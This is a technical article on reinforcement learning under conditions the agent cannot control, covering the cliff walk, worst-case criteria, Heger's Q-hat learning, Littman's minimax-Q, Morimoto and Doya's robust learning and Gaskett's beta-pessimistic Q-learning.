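# Reinforcement learning under conditions the agent cannot control

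## What a learning agent controls and what it does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of its current state, picks an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to a new state. The agent's action only partly determines what happens next. A gust of wind, a worn motor, a rival's move or a person pressing a stop button can also affect it. An uncontrolled condition is anything the agent does not choose that affects its rewards or next state.

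Researchers treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the boundary between the two rarely matches the physical edge of a machine. A robot's motors, joints and cameras belong to the environment even though they are inside its casing. The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still have to learn what to do in it, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's Cube turns and still have to learn how to solve one.

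### The standard model

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks a in s.

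The agent's aim concerns the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. If every attempt ends, γ can be 1.

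The action value Q(s,a) is the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Action values at one state depend on action values at the next, and the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses that dependence:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

The equation holds two averages. The outer sum runs over next states, which the environment settles, and the inner sum runs over next actions, which the policy settles. For the best possible policy the inner average gives way to a maximum:

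Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

A designer who knew P and R could solve these equations directly. Reinforcement learning is for cases where P and R are unknown and the agent has to estimate Q from its experience.

### Two learning rules and a cliff

Two of the best-known rules for doing so are Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, which dates from 1994 and takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Both keep a table of estimates. After each step they move one entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

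Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while the Sarsa target uses the value of the next action the agent does take. The two rules are identical if the agent acts greedily, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimated value (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*). But a greedy agent may never discover that an action it neglects is better, so agents explore, commonly by taking a random action with a small probability ε.

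Q-learning and Sarsa depend on exploration in different ways. Q-learning finds the best action values under almost any exploration method, so long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its random steps. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa also reaches the optimum if the agent keeps trying every action but becomes greedy in the limit.

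The standard illustration is the cliff walk, a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the exploration rate ε is 0.1.

The shortest route takes thirteen moves: up one square, along the edge and down to the goal. Q-learning learns this route, which is correct as a plan, but the agent following it still takes a random action one time in ten. A quarter of those random actions go straight down, so the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each square beside the drop. Over ten such squares, the chance of falling is about 22 per cent, leaving aside slips in other directions. The Q-learning target does not include this risk because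 it uses the value of the best next action, which is never to step off the cliff.

The Sarsa target includes the risk of a random step off the edge. Sometimes the next action is "down", which has a value below −100, and the update carries that value back to the move that brought the agent to the edge. On average, this risk subtracts at least 2.5 points per edge square, whereas walking one row higher adds only two moves to the whole trip. Sarsa therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, and during learning it collects more reward per attempt than Q-learning does. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both rules end up with the edge route.

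The agent's exploration is the only source of randomness in this grid. The cliff stays put and every move goes where it should, so the danger comes entirely from exploration, which affects the greedy policy much as a faulty motor would. John (1994) made this point in the title of a paper, *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which, for an agent that never explores, going right from one state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. When the agent explores half the time, left becomes the better choice, at 58.8 against 58.6. These margins are small, but Singh and colleagues note that other environments produce larger ones. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers both exploration noise and defective actuators in a single formal model, in which the distribution of executed actions depends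 on the policy but can differ from it.

Which route is better depends on whether the random steps continue after training. If they stop, Sarsa's detour wastes a few moves on every trip. If they come from a motor that will keep slipping, a robot that takes the edge route will eventually fall and be destroyed.

### Six kinds of uncontrolled condition

| Kind | What lies outside the agent's choice | Everyday example |
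|---|---|---|
| Chance outcomes | Which of several possible results follows an action | A driver brakes on a wet road, and the car sometimes skids |
| A wrong model | How the real environment differs from the designer's picture of it | A robot that learned to walk in a simulator meets a more slippery floor |
| Exogenous variables | A condition that evolves independently of the agent's actions | The weather outside a house with automatic heating |
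| Opponents | The moves of someone with contrary aims | The other player in a game of chess |
| False observations | The gap between the reported state and the true one | A thermostat in direct sun reads too warm |
| Action overrides | The gap between the chosen action and the executed one | A driving instructor presses the second brake pedal |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Someone who throws a die often enough can learn its odds but still can't predict the next throw. A wrong model is a mistake about the odds, which more experience can in principle correct. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) formulates the problem with a nominal model, which is the designer's best single estimate and may be a factory setting or a simulator. The real system's transition probabilities and rewards may differ from this estimate and may change over time.

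Unlike successive rolls of a die, outdoor temperatures on successive days are strongly correlated. The heating does not affect them, so a designer can test any new heating policy fairly by replaying last winter's temperatures. Recorded chess games cannot be replayed this way, because the opponent would have responded differently to different moves.

One physical cause can fall under several of these headings. Wind is a chance outcome if it comes in unpredictable gusts, and an exogenous variable if the agent has a forecast. A cautious designer may even treat it as an adversary, meaning something that picks conditions to lower the agent's return, and assume that it always blows from the worst direction. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, handles this overlap by separating where a disturbance enters from how it arises. A disturbance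 may enter through the agent's observations (of its state or its reward), its actions or the environment, and in each place it may be random or adversarial. For the environment, the collection also includes changes to the robot's own body, such as a torso length that goes from 0.3 to 0.5, and outside disturbances such as wind, friction and human intervention. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts the field in much the same two ways. The six kinds in the table mix where and how, so a hacker who feeds a car false camera images belongs in two rows.

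### What the average hides

Reinforcement learning agents are conventionally judged by their expected return. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the field's conventions that should be reconsidered. It is a problem for an agent exposed to rare disasters, because an average weights each loss by its probability. A loss of 10,000 points that occurs once in a million trips lowers the expected return by only 0.01 points per trip, so a shortcut that carries this risk but saves one point per trip still raises the expected return.

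*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small example, devised by Matthias Heger in 1994, that shows how much risk an agent can accept for a small gain in expected return. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst possible return of 44 + 2γ. For another policy, both are 310 + 2γ. Maximising expected return selects the first policy, which gains 1 point on average but has a worst possible return 266 points lower.

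A designer can increase the penalty for a disaster until the safer policy has the better average return, but the designer then has to assign the disaster a number, and the agent has to experience it. If the loss occurs once in a million trips, an agent that has made a thousand trips has had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. Until the agent sees the loss, its estimates are the same as they would be if the loss could not happen.

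The alternative is the worst-case criterion, by which the designer chooses the policy with the best return under the least favourable conditions that the problem allows. In symbols, the designer replaces "maximise E[G] over π" with "maximise, over π, the minimum of E[G] over w", where w stands for the conditions. García and Fernández distinguish worst cases that come from the system's randomness from those that come from not knowing its parameters. This distinction has large practical effects because the choice of policy depends on what w ranges over.

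An agent can either do nothing and score 0, or accept a gamble that gains 3 points or loses 1 with equal probability, which is worth 1 point on average. If the minimum is taken over chance outcomes, the gamble is worth −1 and the agent declines it, and would do so even if the loss came up only once in a thousand times. If the minimum is taken over possible models instead, and the designer puts the probability of loss between 0.4 and 0.6, the least favourable model gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the agent accepts. If the upper limit rises to 0.8, the value falls to −0.2 and the agent declines again. How much the agent gives up by being cautious therefore depends on what the minimum is taken over and on how wide a range, or uncertainty set, the designer allows.

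Each option changes the Bellman equation differently. A minimum over chance outcomes replaces the average over next states. García and Fernández report that a rule of this kind was extremely pessimistic when Chris Gaskett tried it in 2003 on a cliff grid with random outcomes. A minimum over models keeps the average but computes it with the worst admissible P. In a game, the opponent's move enters the equation as a second action, and the minimum is over that action. If its sensors may be wrong, an agent can take the minimum over the true states that might have produced a reading. It can also take the minimum over its own next action, and the cliff walk suggests why this could be useful, since the damage there comes from the agent's own slip.

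### Three meanings of "conservative"

Writers on these methods often call them conservative, and they use the word for at least three different things.

In the first sense, it describes a pessimistic target. The learning rule moves its estimates towards a value below the expected return, such as the value under the worst outcome, so the agent learns to avoid actions that could go badly.

In the second sense it describes a small change of policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, call an update conservative when the new policy is a mixture of the current policy π and a greedy policy π′:

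π_new(a|s) = (1 − m) π(a|s) + m π′(a|s)

With a mixing weight m of 0.1, the agent follows the greedy policy π′ in a tenth of its choices and its old policy in the rest. This is meant to limit the damage when π′ rests on faulty estimates. The formula does not lower the value of risky actions, so an agent that updates this way may keep walking along the edge of the cliff indefinitely.

The third sense of "conservative" is caution about actions with little data. An agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour cannot try an action to check its estimate. Some actions that rarely appear in the record will have estimates that are too high by chance, and a rule that picks the highest estimate will choose those actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the learning rule so that, if the penalty is large enough,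 the estimated value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) also uses "conservative" for a lower-bound guarantee, but to address the errors that arise when a compact formula or neural network replaces the full table of values.

The first and third senses both lead to low estimates, but more experience affects those estimates differently. Kumar and colleagues observe that the penalty needed for their bound shrinks as the data grow. A target based on the worst outcome stays low, because a million more trips may show how rare the fall is without making it any less bad.

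## Learning for the worst case, 1994 to 2005

In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Matthias Heger (1994) adapted Q-learning to the worst case. He warned that relying on expected value to make decisions can be dangerous, and noted that most reinforcement learning researchers had ignored the alternatives from decision theory. His learning rule, Q̂-learning ("Q-hat learning"), finds the policy with the lowest worst-case total discounted cost. If costs are treated as negative rewards, this policy has the highest worst-case return.

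### Heger's Q̂-learning

García and Fernández write the rule in terms of rewards:

Q̂(s,a) ← min [ Q̂(s,a), r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′) ]

The second term in the brackets is the ordinary Q-learning target. If the target is lower than the current estimate, the estimate drops to it at once; otherwise, the estimate stays the same.

An agent might face a gamble that gains 3 points or loses 1 with equal probability and then ends the attempt. If the agent's estimate starts at 10, the first win lowers it to 3, and further wins have no effect. The first loss lowers it to −1, where it stays however often the agent wins afterwards. Under ordinary Q-learning, the estimate would keep moving up and down around the average of 1.

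Q-learning estimates an average, which depends on how often each result occurs, so it needs the learning rate α to keep any single result from counting too much. Q̂-learning has no learning rate because it tracks the worst (smallest) result, and observing that result once is enough, however rarely it occurs.

The initial estimates matter more than in Q-learning, because an estimate that starts too low can never rise. If the agent began the gamble with an estimate of −5, it would keep that value forever. Every initial estimate must be at least as high as the true worst-case value. When no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, a starting value of 10 is always high enough, since no return can be larger than 1/(1 − γ). If the agent then keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates fall towards values that satisfy

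Q̂(s,a) = min over s′ of [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′,a′) ]

where the minimum covers every next state s′ with a probability above zero, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward when the action leads to s′. The size of the probability does not appear in the equation.

García and Fernández describe Q̂ as essentially a lower bound on value, which is true of the final estimates. During learning the estimates are still falling, so an action that has not yet gone badly has too high an estimate. A greedy agent keeps returning to such actions, which makes it explore, but it has to experience each worst outcome once before it can avoid it. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand takes a thousand tries on average to occur.

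The rule also cannot correct an estimate after a falsely low reward. If a faulty sensor once reports a reward of −100, the estimate stays at that level even after an engineer replaces the sensor. In Q-learning with α = 0.1, the effect of the same error would shrink to about 1 per cent of its original size after 44 further updates of that estimate.

In Heger's example of two policies, Q-learning would pick the riskier one because its expected return is one point higher. With Q̂-learning, once the agent has experienced the riskier policy's worst return, it values the policy at that return and picks the safer one.

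When γ is 0.9, the riskier policy has an expected return of 312.8 and a worst return of 45.8, but these figures don't show how likely the worst return is. Suppose the policy has only two possible results. If the bad one occurs half the time, the good one must be worth 579.8 to give the same average. If the bad one occurs once in a thousand attempts, the good one need only be worth about 313.1. Q̂-learning rejects the policy in both cases, but so would a criterion that gave the worst case far less weight. A designer who scored each policy by a weighted mix of its expected and worst returns would choose the safer one as soon as the worst return had a weight above 1/267, or about 0.4 per cent.

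### Ignoring the rarest outcomes

Heger also introduced a milder criterion, the α-value, where α is a probability, not the learning rate. The α-value of a policy is the highest return that the policy falls short of with probability at most α. The criterion ignores returns below this value. When α is zero, the α-value is the worst-case return.

For example, a delivery route might earn 10 points on 999 trips out of 1,000 and lose 1,000 points on the other. The route is worth 10 when α = 0.01, because the loss is rare enough to ignore, but −1,000 when α = 0.0001.

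The α-value does not depend on how bad the ignored returns are. If the rare loss on the delivery route were a million points, the value at α = 0.01 would still be 10. It is also hard to turn into a learning rule like Q̂-learning, because α applies to the return of a whole attempt, and an agent can't get the same result by discarding the rare outcomes of each step. If ten steps each carry a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent, but an agent that applied a 1 per cent threshold to each step would ignore all of it.

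Large tasks have too many states to store their values in a table, and a neural network or another compact approximation may never reach the correct values. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) analysed how much performance an agent loses by acting on imperfect values, and extended earlier results for expected return to the worst-case criterion. According to García and Fernández, Jiang and colleagues developed a convergence theory in 1998 for Q̂-learning when groups of states share one estimate. Sharing makes Q̂-learning more pessimistic, because the worst outcome in any state of a group sets the estimate for the whole group.

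### Littman's minimax-Q

Q̂-learning treats chance as though an opponent controlled it. In the same year, Michael Littman published a rule for environments that contain a real opponent. The idea came from a video game called sumo. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that a player needed some random behaviour to fake out the other side, which Q-learning could not produce.

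*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) used the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which extends the MDP with a second set of actions for an opponent. In each state s, the agent picks an action a and the opponent picks an action o. Together the two actions determine the reward R(s,a,o) and the probabilities P(s′|s,a,o) of the next state. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, and the opponent tries to minimise it. An MDP is a Markov game in which the opponent has only one action. Littman later learned that game theorists already called the model a stochastic game and had proved convergence results for it in 1953, four years before the MDP appeared.

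Every MDP has a policy that is at least as good as any other from every state, but many games do not, because a policy that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. Game theorists therefore rate each policy by its worst result against any opponent. Littman adopted the same standard, and noted that it favours policies that can force a draw against anyone over those that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others.

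The best policy by this standard may have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices, while one who chooses each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. A random policy never has this advantage in an MDP or in a game with alternating turns. It arises in rock, paper, scissors because the players move at the same time.

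To find the right probabilities, minimax-Q solves a small optimisation problem in each state. Let Q(s,a,o) be the value of action a against the opponent's action o, and let π(a) be the probability that the agent chooses a. The agent looks for the largest number V such that

Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,o) ≥ V for every opponent action o

subject to the probabilities being non-negative and adding up to 1. All these conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can solve the problem exactly. The result is both a policy for the state and a value V(s) that the agent can guarantee itself.

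Suppose an attacker can go left or right, and a defender can guard one side. An unguarded left side is worth 1 to the attacker, an unguarded right side is worth 0.5, and a guarded side is worth nothing. An attacker who always chooses the same side is guaranteed nothing, because the defender can guard that side. If the attacker instead goes left with probability p, the attacker's average payoff is 0.5(1 − p) when the defender guards the left and p when the defender guards the right. The attacker wants the smaller of these two numbers to be as large as possible, which happens when they are equal, at p = 1/3. This guarantees the attacker 1/3 on average. The attacker should use the better side only a third of the time because the defender has more reason to guard it.

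Minimax-Q learns the values of Q(s,a,o) from experience:

Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

After each update, the agent solves the linear programme again for the state it has just left. It has to observe the opponent's action because it keeps a separate estimate for each one. Chance may still affect the next state, so minimax-Q uses a learning rate to average over chance in the usual way. It takes its minimum only over the opponent's moves.

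In a game with alternating turns, the value is max_a min_o Q(s,a,o), and computing it doesn't require a linear programme. Heger's Q̂-learning has the same form, and Littman points out that the environment's random transitions take the opponent's place in it. This imaginary opponent chooses the outcome after the agent has acted, so the agent gains nothing by acting at random.

Minimax-Q has to solve a linear programme at every learning step. Littman considered this a drawback and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough. The 1994 paper did not prove that minimax-Q converges, but Littman and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out general conditions for convergence, which minimax-Q satisfies.

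### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified two-player soccer game, played on a grid of four rows and five columns. On each turn both players choose to move north, south, east or west or stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. After a goal, which is worth one point, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor, γ = 0.9, makes an early goal worth more than a late one. Littman explains that without discounting some games have no optimal strategy, because it is always better to put off a risky move a little longer.

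In one position that Littman describes, a clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever by standing where the attacker wants to go. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's actions. With each method, one policy trained against a player that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same type. The exploration rate was 0.2, and the learning rate fell gradually from 1 to 0.01.

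Littman then froze the policies and matched them against three kinds of opponent for 100,000 steps each. The first moved at random, and the second followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking. The third was a challenger that had used Q-learning to find the weaknesses of the policy it faced. In the first test, each step had a 10 per cent chance of ending the game as a draw, to imitate discounting. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

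| Policy | Random player | Hand-written player | Own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

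Neither Q-learning policy won a game against its challenger. Q-learning finds predictable policies, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies won more than a third of their games against challengers trained to beat them. Since the game is fair, an optimal policy should have won half, so a million steps had not been enough for minimax-Q to converge. The gap between 48.1 and 53.7 per cent against the hand-written player is further evidence of this, because a fully trained minimax-Q policy should not depend on its training partner.

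The drawback of caution is clearest against the random player. All four policies won nearly every completed game, but Q-learning trained against that player won about 11,200 games in 100,000 steps. Minimax-Q, which learns to play against a skilful opponent, won only about 6,500 with the same training partner.

The results against the hand-written player are harder to interpret. The Q-learning policy that won 76.3 per cent of its games happened to have a defence that was perfect against this opponent. The other Q-learning policy's defence was unsuitable, and Littman conceded that a slightly different opponent could have reversed the two policies' results.

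In the retrospective, Littman also acknowledges that the training method is flawed, because an opponent trying to win has no reason to lead the learner through all parts of the game. Minimax-Q may therefore see only a fraction of the states and play very badly in the rest. R-Max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game, avoids this by assuming the highest possible reward in any state it has not visited often enough, so the learner seeks out those states.

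### Morimoto and Doya's disturber

Even without an opponent, many robots have to contend with an imperfect model. Learning by trial and error on a real machine is slow, so engineers often begin in simulation. In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto taught a three-link, two-joint robot to stand up. It learned within 750 simulated trials, then needed another 170 on the real hardware. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000; journal version 2005) proposed a method for handling differences between a model and the real system.

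Morimoto and Doya observed that an error in the model has the same effect as an outside force, since both push the system away from the state that the model predicts. Engineers often represent outside forces as independent random noise, which tends to cancel out over time, but errors in a model may not cancel out. If a pendulum is heavier than it is in the model, the extra weight pulls it down at every moment. Morimoto and Doya therefore planned for the worst disturbance instead of an average one.

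They borrowed the mathematics from H∞ ("H-infinity") control, a branch of engineering that deals with uncertain models. Let w be the disturbance and z the resulting error, for example the distance of a pendulum from upright. The engineer wants a controller that satisfies

∫ z² dt ≤ κ² ∫ w² dt

for every possible disturbance. The number κ limits how strongly the system may amplify a disturbance. (Morimoto and Doya write it as γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor.) If the controller meets this limit, a theorem guarantees that the system remains stable under any modelling error whose own amplification, from z back to w, is below 1/κ. A smaller κ therefore protects against larger errors.

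Moving everything to one side turns the condition into a game. The controller tries to minimise ∫ (z² − κ²w²) dt, and an imaginary adversary tries to maximise it. In the reinforcement learning version, a reward r takes the place of the error, and the players compete over an augmented reward:

q = r + κ²w²

The agent maximises the discounted sum of q, and the adversary, called the disturber, minimises it. The added term κ²w² penalises the disturber for strong disturbances. A stronger disturbance may lower r, but it also increases the penalty, which grows with the square of the disturbance's size. The disturber therefore strengthens the disturbance only while r falls by more than the penalty rises. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to stop. A small κ penalises strong disturbances only lightly, and if κ is too small the game has no solution.

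A critic, an actor and a disturber learn at the same time. The critic estimates the value of each state. The actor picks the control input, such as the torque of a motor, and the disturber picks the disturbance. The actor and the disturber both add a little random noise to their choices. When the result is better than the critic's estimate, the actor adjusts its policy towards the noise it just added, and the disturber adjusts its policy away from the noise it added.

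If the designer knows how the two inputs affect the system and the cost of control is Ru², formulas can replace the actor and the disturber. The best control pushes the state up the slope of the value function with a strength proportional to 1/R, and the worst disturbance pushes it down the slope with a strength proportional to 1/κ².

Morimoto and Doya first checked the method on a simulated pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are nearly linear and H∞ theory gives an exact answer. The critic's values converged to that answer, and the actor and the disturber came close to it. Learning began from a controller that could already keep the pendulum stable.

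In the harder test, the agent had to swing the pendulum up and balance it. It trained on a 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The settings R = 0.04 and κ = 0.22 were severe. For a disturbance that acts on the pendulum in the same way as the motor, the formulas give a worst case that opposes the control with 83 per cent of its strength.

Both the robust controller and a standard reinforcement learning controller learned to swing the pendulum up, and the standard one needed fewer swings. Morimoto and Doya then increased the pendulum's weight to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard controller failed. The comparison covers only one altered pendulum in simulation, so it does not show how far the weight or friction could change before the robust controller also failed. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement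 Learning* (2017) later applied the same idea, treating modelling errors as extra forces, to deep neural networks.

### The case against pure worst-case criteria

The main objection to the worst-case criterion is that a very unlikely event can determine the agent's choice. García and Fernández, drawing on a 2002 paper by Mihatsch and Neuneier, call the criterion too restrictive because it accounts for severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. If a short route has a one-in-a-billion risk of a collision and a long route has none, an agent that follows the criterion takes the long route, even if it is ten times as long.

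The criterion can also fail to give guidance. A car can crash on either a motorway or an icy mountain track, and if a crash is equally bad on both, the two roads have the same worst return. The criterion then gives no reason to prefer the motorway. Gaskett concluded from the 2003 test of Q̂-learning that such pessimism could do more harm than good.

In practice, the effect of a rare event on a Q̂-learning agent also depends on luck. Suppose a hundred identical robots each try an action 100,000 times, and the action leads to disaster once in a million tries. About ten of the robots will experience the disaster and permanently lower the value they assign to the action, while the other ninety or so will go on valuing it as if it were safe.

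This objection applies less to Morimoto and Doya's method. It does not use probabilities either, but the disturber's penalty rises with the square of the disturbance, so an enormous force does not dominate the result merely because it is possible. However, the designer must choose κ, which determines how much performance the agent gives up under normal conditions.

The objection is much weaker when there is a real opponent, because the opponent decides how often the bad event happens. The Q-learning policy that won 99.4 per cent of its soccer games against a random player had a weakness that random play rarely exposed, but its challenger found it and won every game. Minimax-Q is also less pessimistic than Q̂-learning, since it still averages over events the opponent does not control, such as who gets the ball after a goal.

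Some researchers have replied that an agent that keeps learning does not need a worst-case policy. If it loses because it has become predictable, it can change its behaviour, so it may never need a random policy. Littman accepted in 1994 that this was true to some extent, but warned that a devious opponent could lead such an agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. The retrospective adds that it is reasonable to want a finished policy that works without further learning, as is standard in other kinds of machine learning.

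The argument for worst-case learning also assumes that the opponent's interests are directly opposed to the agent's. Other drivers may compete for a gap in traffic, but they do not want a collision, and an agent that expects them to cause one will wait longer than it needs to. Littman had hoped to extend the 1994 work to games where interests only partly conflict, but these turned out to be far more subtle, and he doubts that they have a meaningful general solution.

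## Gaskett's compromise between optimism and pessimism, 2003

Chris Gaskett came to the subject from robotics. In *Q-Learning for robot control*, Gaskett (2002) developed a form of Q-learning for continuous quantities such as speed and position, and tested it on a camera-guided mobile robot and a moving camera head. A practical algorithm for such machines has to cope with delays in sensing and movement and with incorrect sensor data.

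Gaskett (2003), in *Reinforcement learning under circumstances beyond its control*, pointed out that existing cautious methods allowed for uncertainty about where an action leads, but not about which actions the agent will take at later steps. Q̂-learning, for instance, assumes the worst result from every action, yet also assumes the agent will choose the best action at the next step. Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning, an algorithm that "does not assume complete control".

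### The update

Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by its best action. Gaskett's target mixes the values of the best and worst actions:

r + γ [ (1 − β) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets the degree of pessimism. The full update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards this target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α { r + γ [ (1 − β) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ] − Q(s,a) }

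García and Fernández print the update without the final −Q(s,a), but the rule does not work without it. If an action always earned 1 point and ended the attempt, its estimate would grow by α at every update without limit. With the term restored, the estimate settles at 1.

At β = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. For any β, the estimates should settle at values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ (1 − β) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

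The average over next states is the same as in the ordinary Bellman equation. If γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Changing every Q by at most d changes the maximum and the minimum by at most d, so the right-hand side changes by at most γd. Applying the equation repeatedly therefore shrinks the difference between any two sets of values toward zero. The same argument works for ordinary Q-learning.

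The formula also describes an agent that sometimes loses control. At each later step, the agent takes its best action with probability 1 − β and is forced to take its worst with probability β. Many years later, researchers studying overridden actions started from this kind of agent and arrived at the same target.

Sarsa also allows for future mistakes, but only those the agent makes while exploring. At the edge squares of the cliff walk, a β of 0.025 implies the same chance of falling as an exploration rate of 0.1, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to an exploration rate of 0.4. Sarsa becomes less cautious as exploration fades, whereas β stays at the value the designer sets. A designer can therefore train a robot with one amount of random movement while preparing it for a different amount.

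Like Q-learning, the rule can learn from actions that the agent did not choose. Gaskett had already used this property in the 2002 thesis, where the algorithm learned by passively observing a robot's actions, which shortened the experiments. However, β-pessimistic Q-learning needs a good estimate of the worst action as well as the best. An agent that has never stepped off the cliff still has its initial estimate for that step, and if that estimate is too high, the minimum will be too.

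### From the Hurwicz criterion to the agent's next action

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the update to the Hurwicz criterion, a rule from decision theory that takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It is meant for decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities. The decision maker finds the best and worst possible results of each option and gives the option a score:

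score = h × best result + (1 − h) × worst result

The weight h measures how optimistic the decision maker is. Only the best result counts at h = 1 and only the worst at h = 0, the latter being the worst-case criterion that Heger used. A gamble that either gains 3 points or loses 1 scores 4h − 1, so a decision maker whose alternative is 0 points would accept it if h were above 1/4.

Gaskett's β corresponds to 1 − h, but it applies to something different. In the Hurwicz criterion, the best and worst results come from circumstances that the decision maker does not choose. In Gaskett's update they come from the agent's own next actions. Law and García and Fernández both describe the case β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, which suggests that it is the same as Q̂-learning. But Q̂-learning takes the worst outcome and then the best action. With β = 1, Gaskett's rule averages over outcomes and then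 takes the worst action:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) min_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Two small tasks without discounting show how far apart the results of the two rules can be.

| Task | Q-learning | Q̂-learning | β-pessimistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a gamble that gains 3 or loses 1 with equal probability and ends the attempt | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Step onto a ledge where every move works as intended; one next action gains 10, another loses 100 | 10 | 10 | −100 |

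The gamble has no next action, so β has no effect on it. The ledge has no random outcomes, so Q̂-learning gives it the same value as Q-learning. An agent with β = 1 expects to take the worst possible action at every later step, so it can never gain from a plan that needs two good decisions in a row.

### The stochastic cliff

Gaskett compared the rules on a cliff grid in which actions had random outcomes. Law gives the fuller of two second-hand accounts of the experiment. The other, by García and Fernández, follows Law's wording so closely that it adds no independent confirmation.

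In the first test, the agent chose its actions greedily. With Q̂-learning, it learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. This follows from the worst-case criterion. If the agent can slip on any move, the worst outcome of every route may be a fall, and each step before the fall adds to the penalty. Jumping immediately then minimizes the worst-case penalty.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which ends the attempt. Without discounting, jumping is worth −100, while taking one step and then falling is worth −101. Discounting can reverse this order. With γ = 0.9, taking a step first is worth −1 − 0.9 × 100 = −91, so the agent prefers to delay the fall. With these penalties, jumping is the better choice only if γ is above 0.99.

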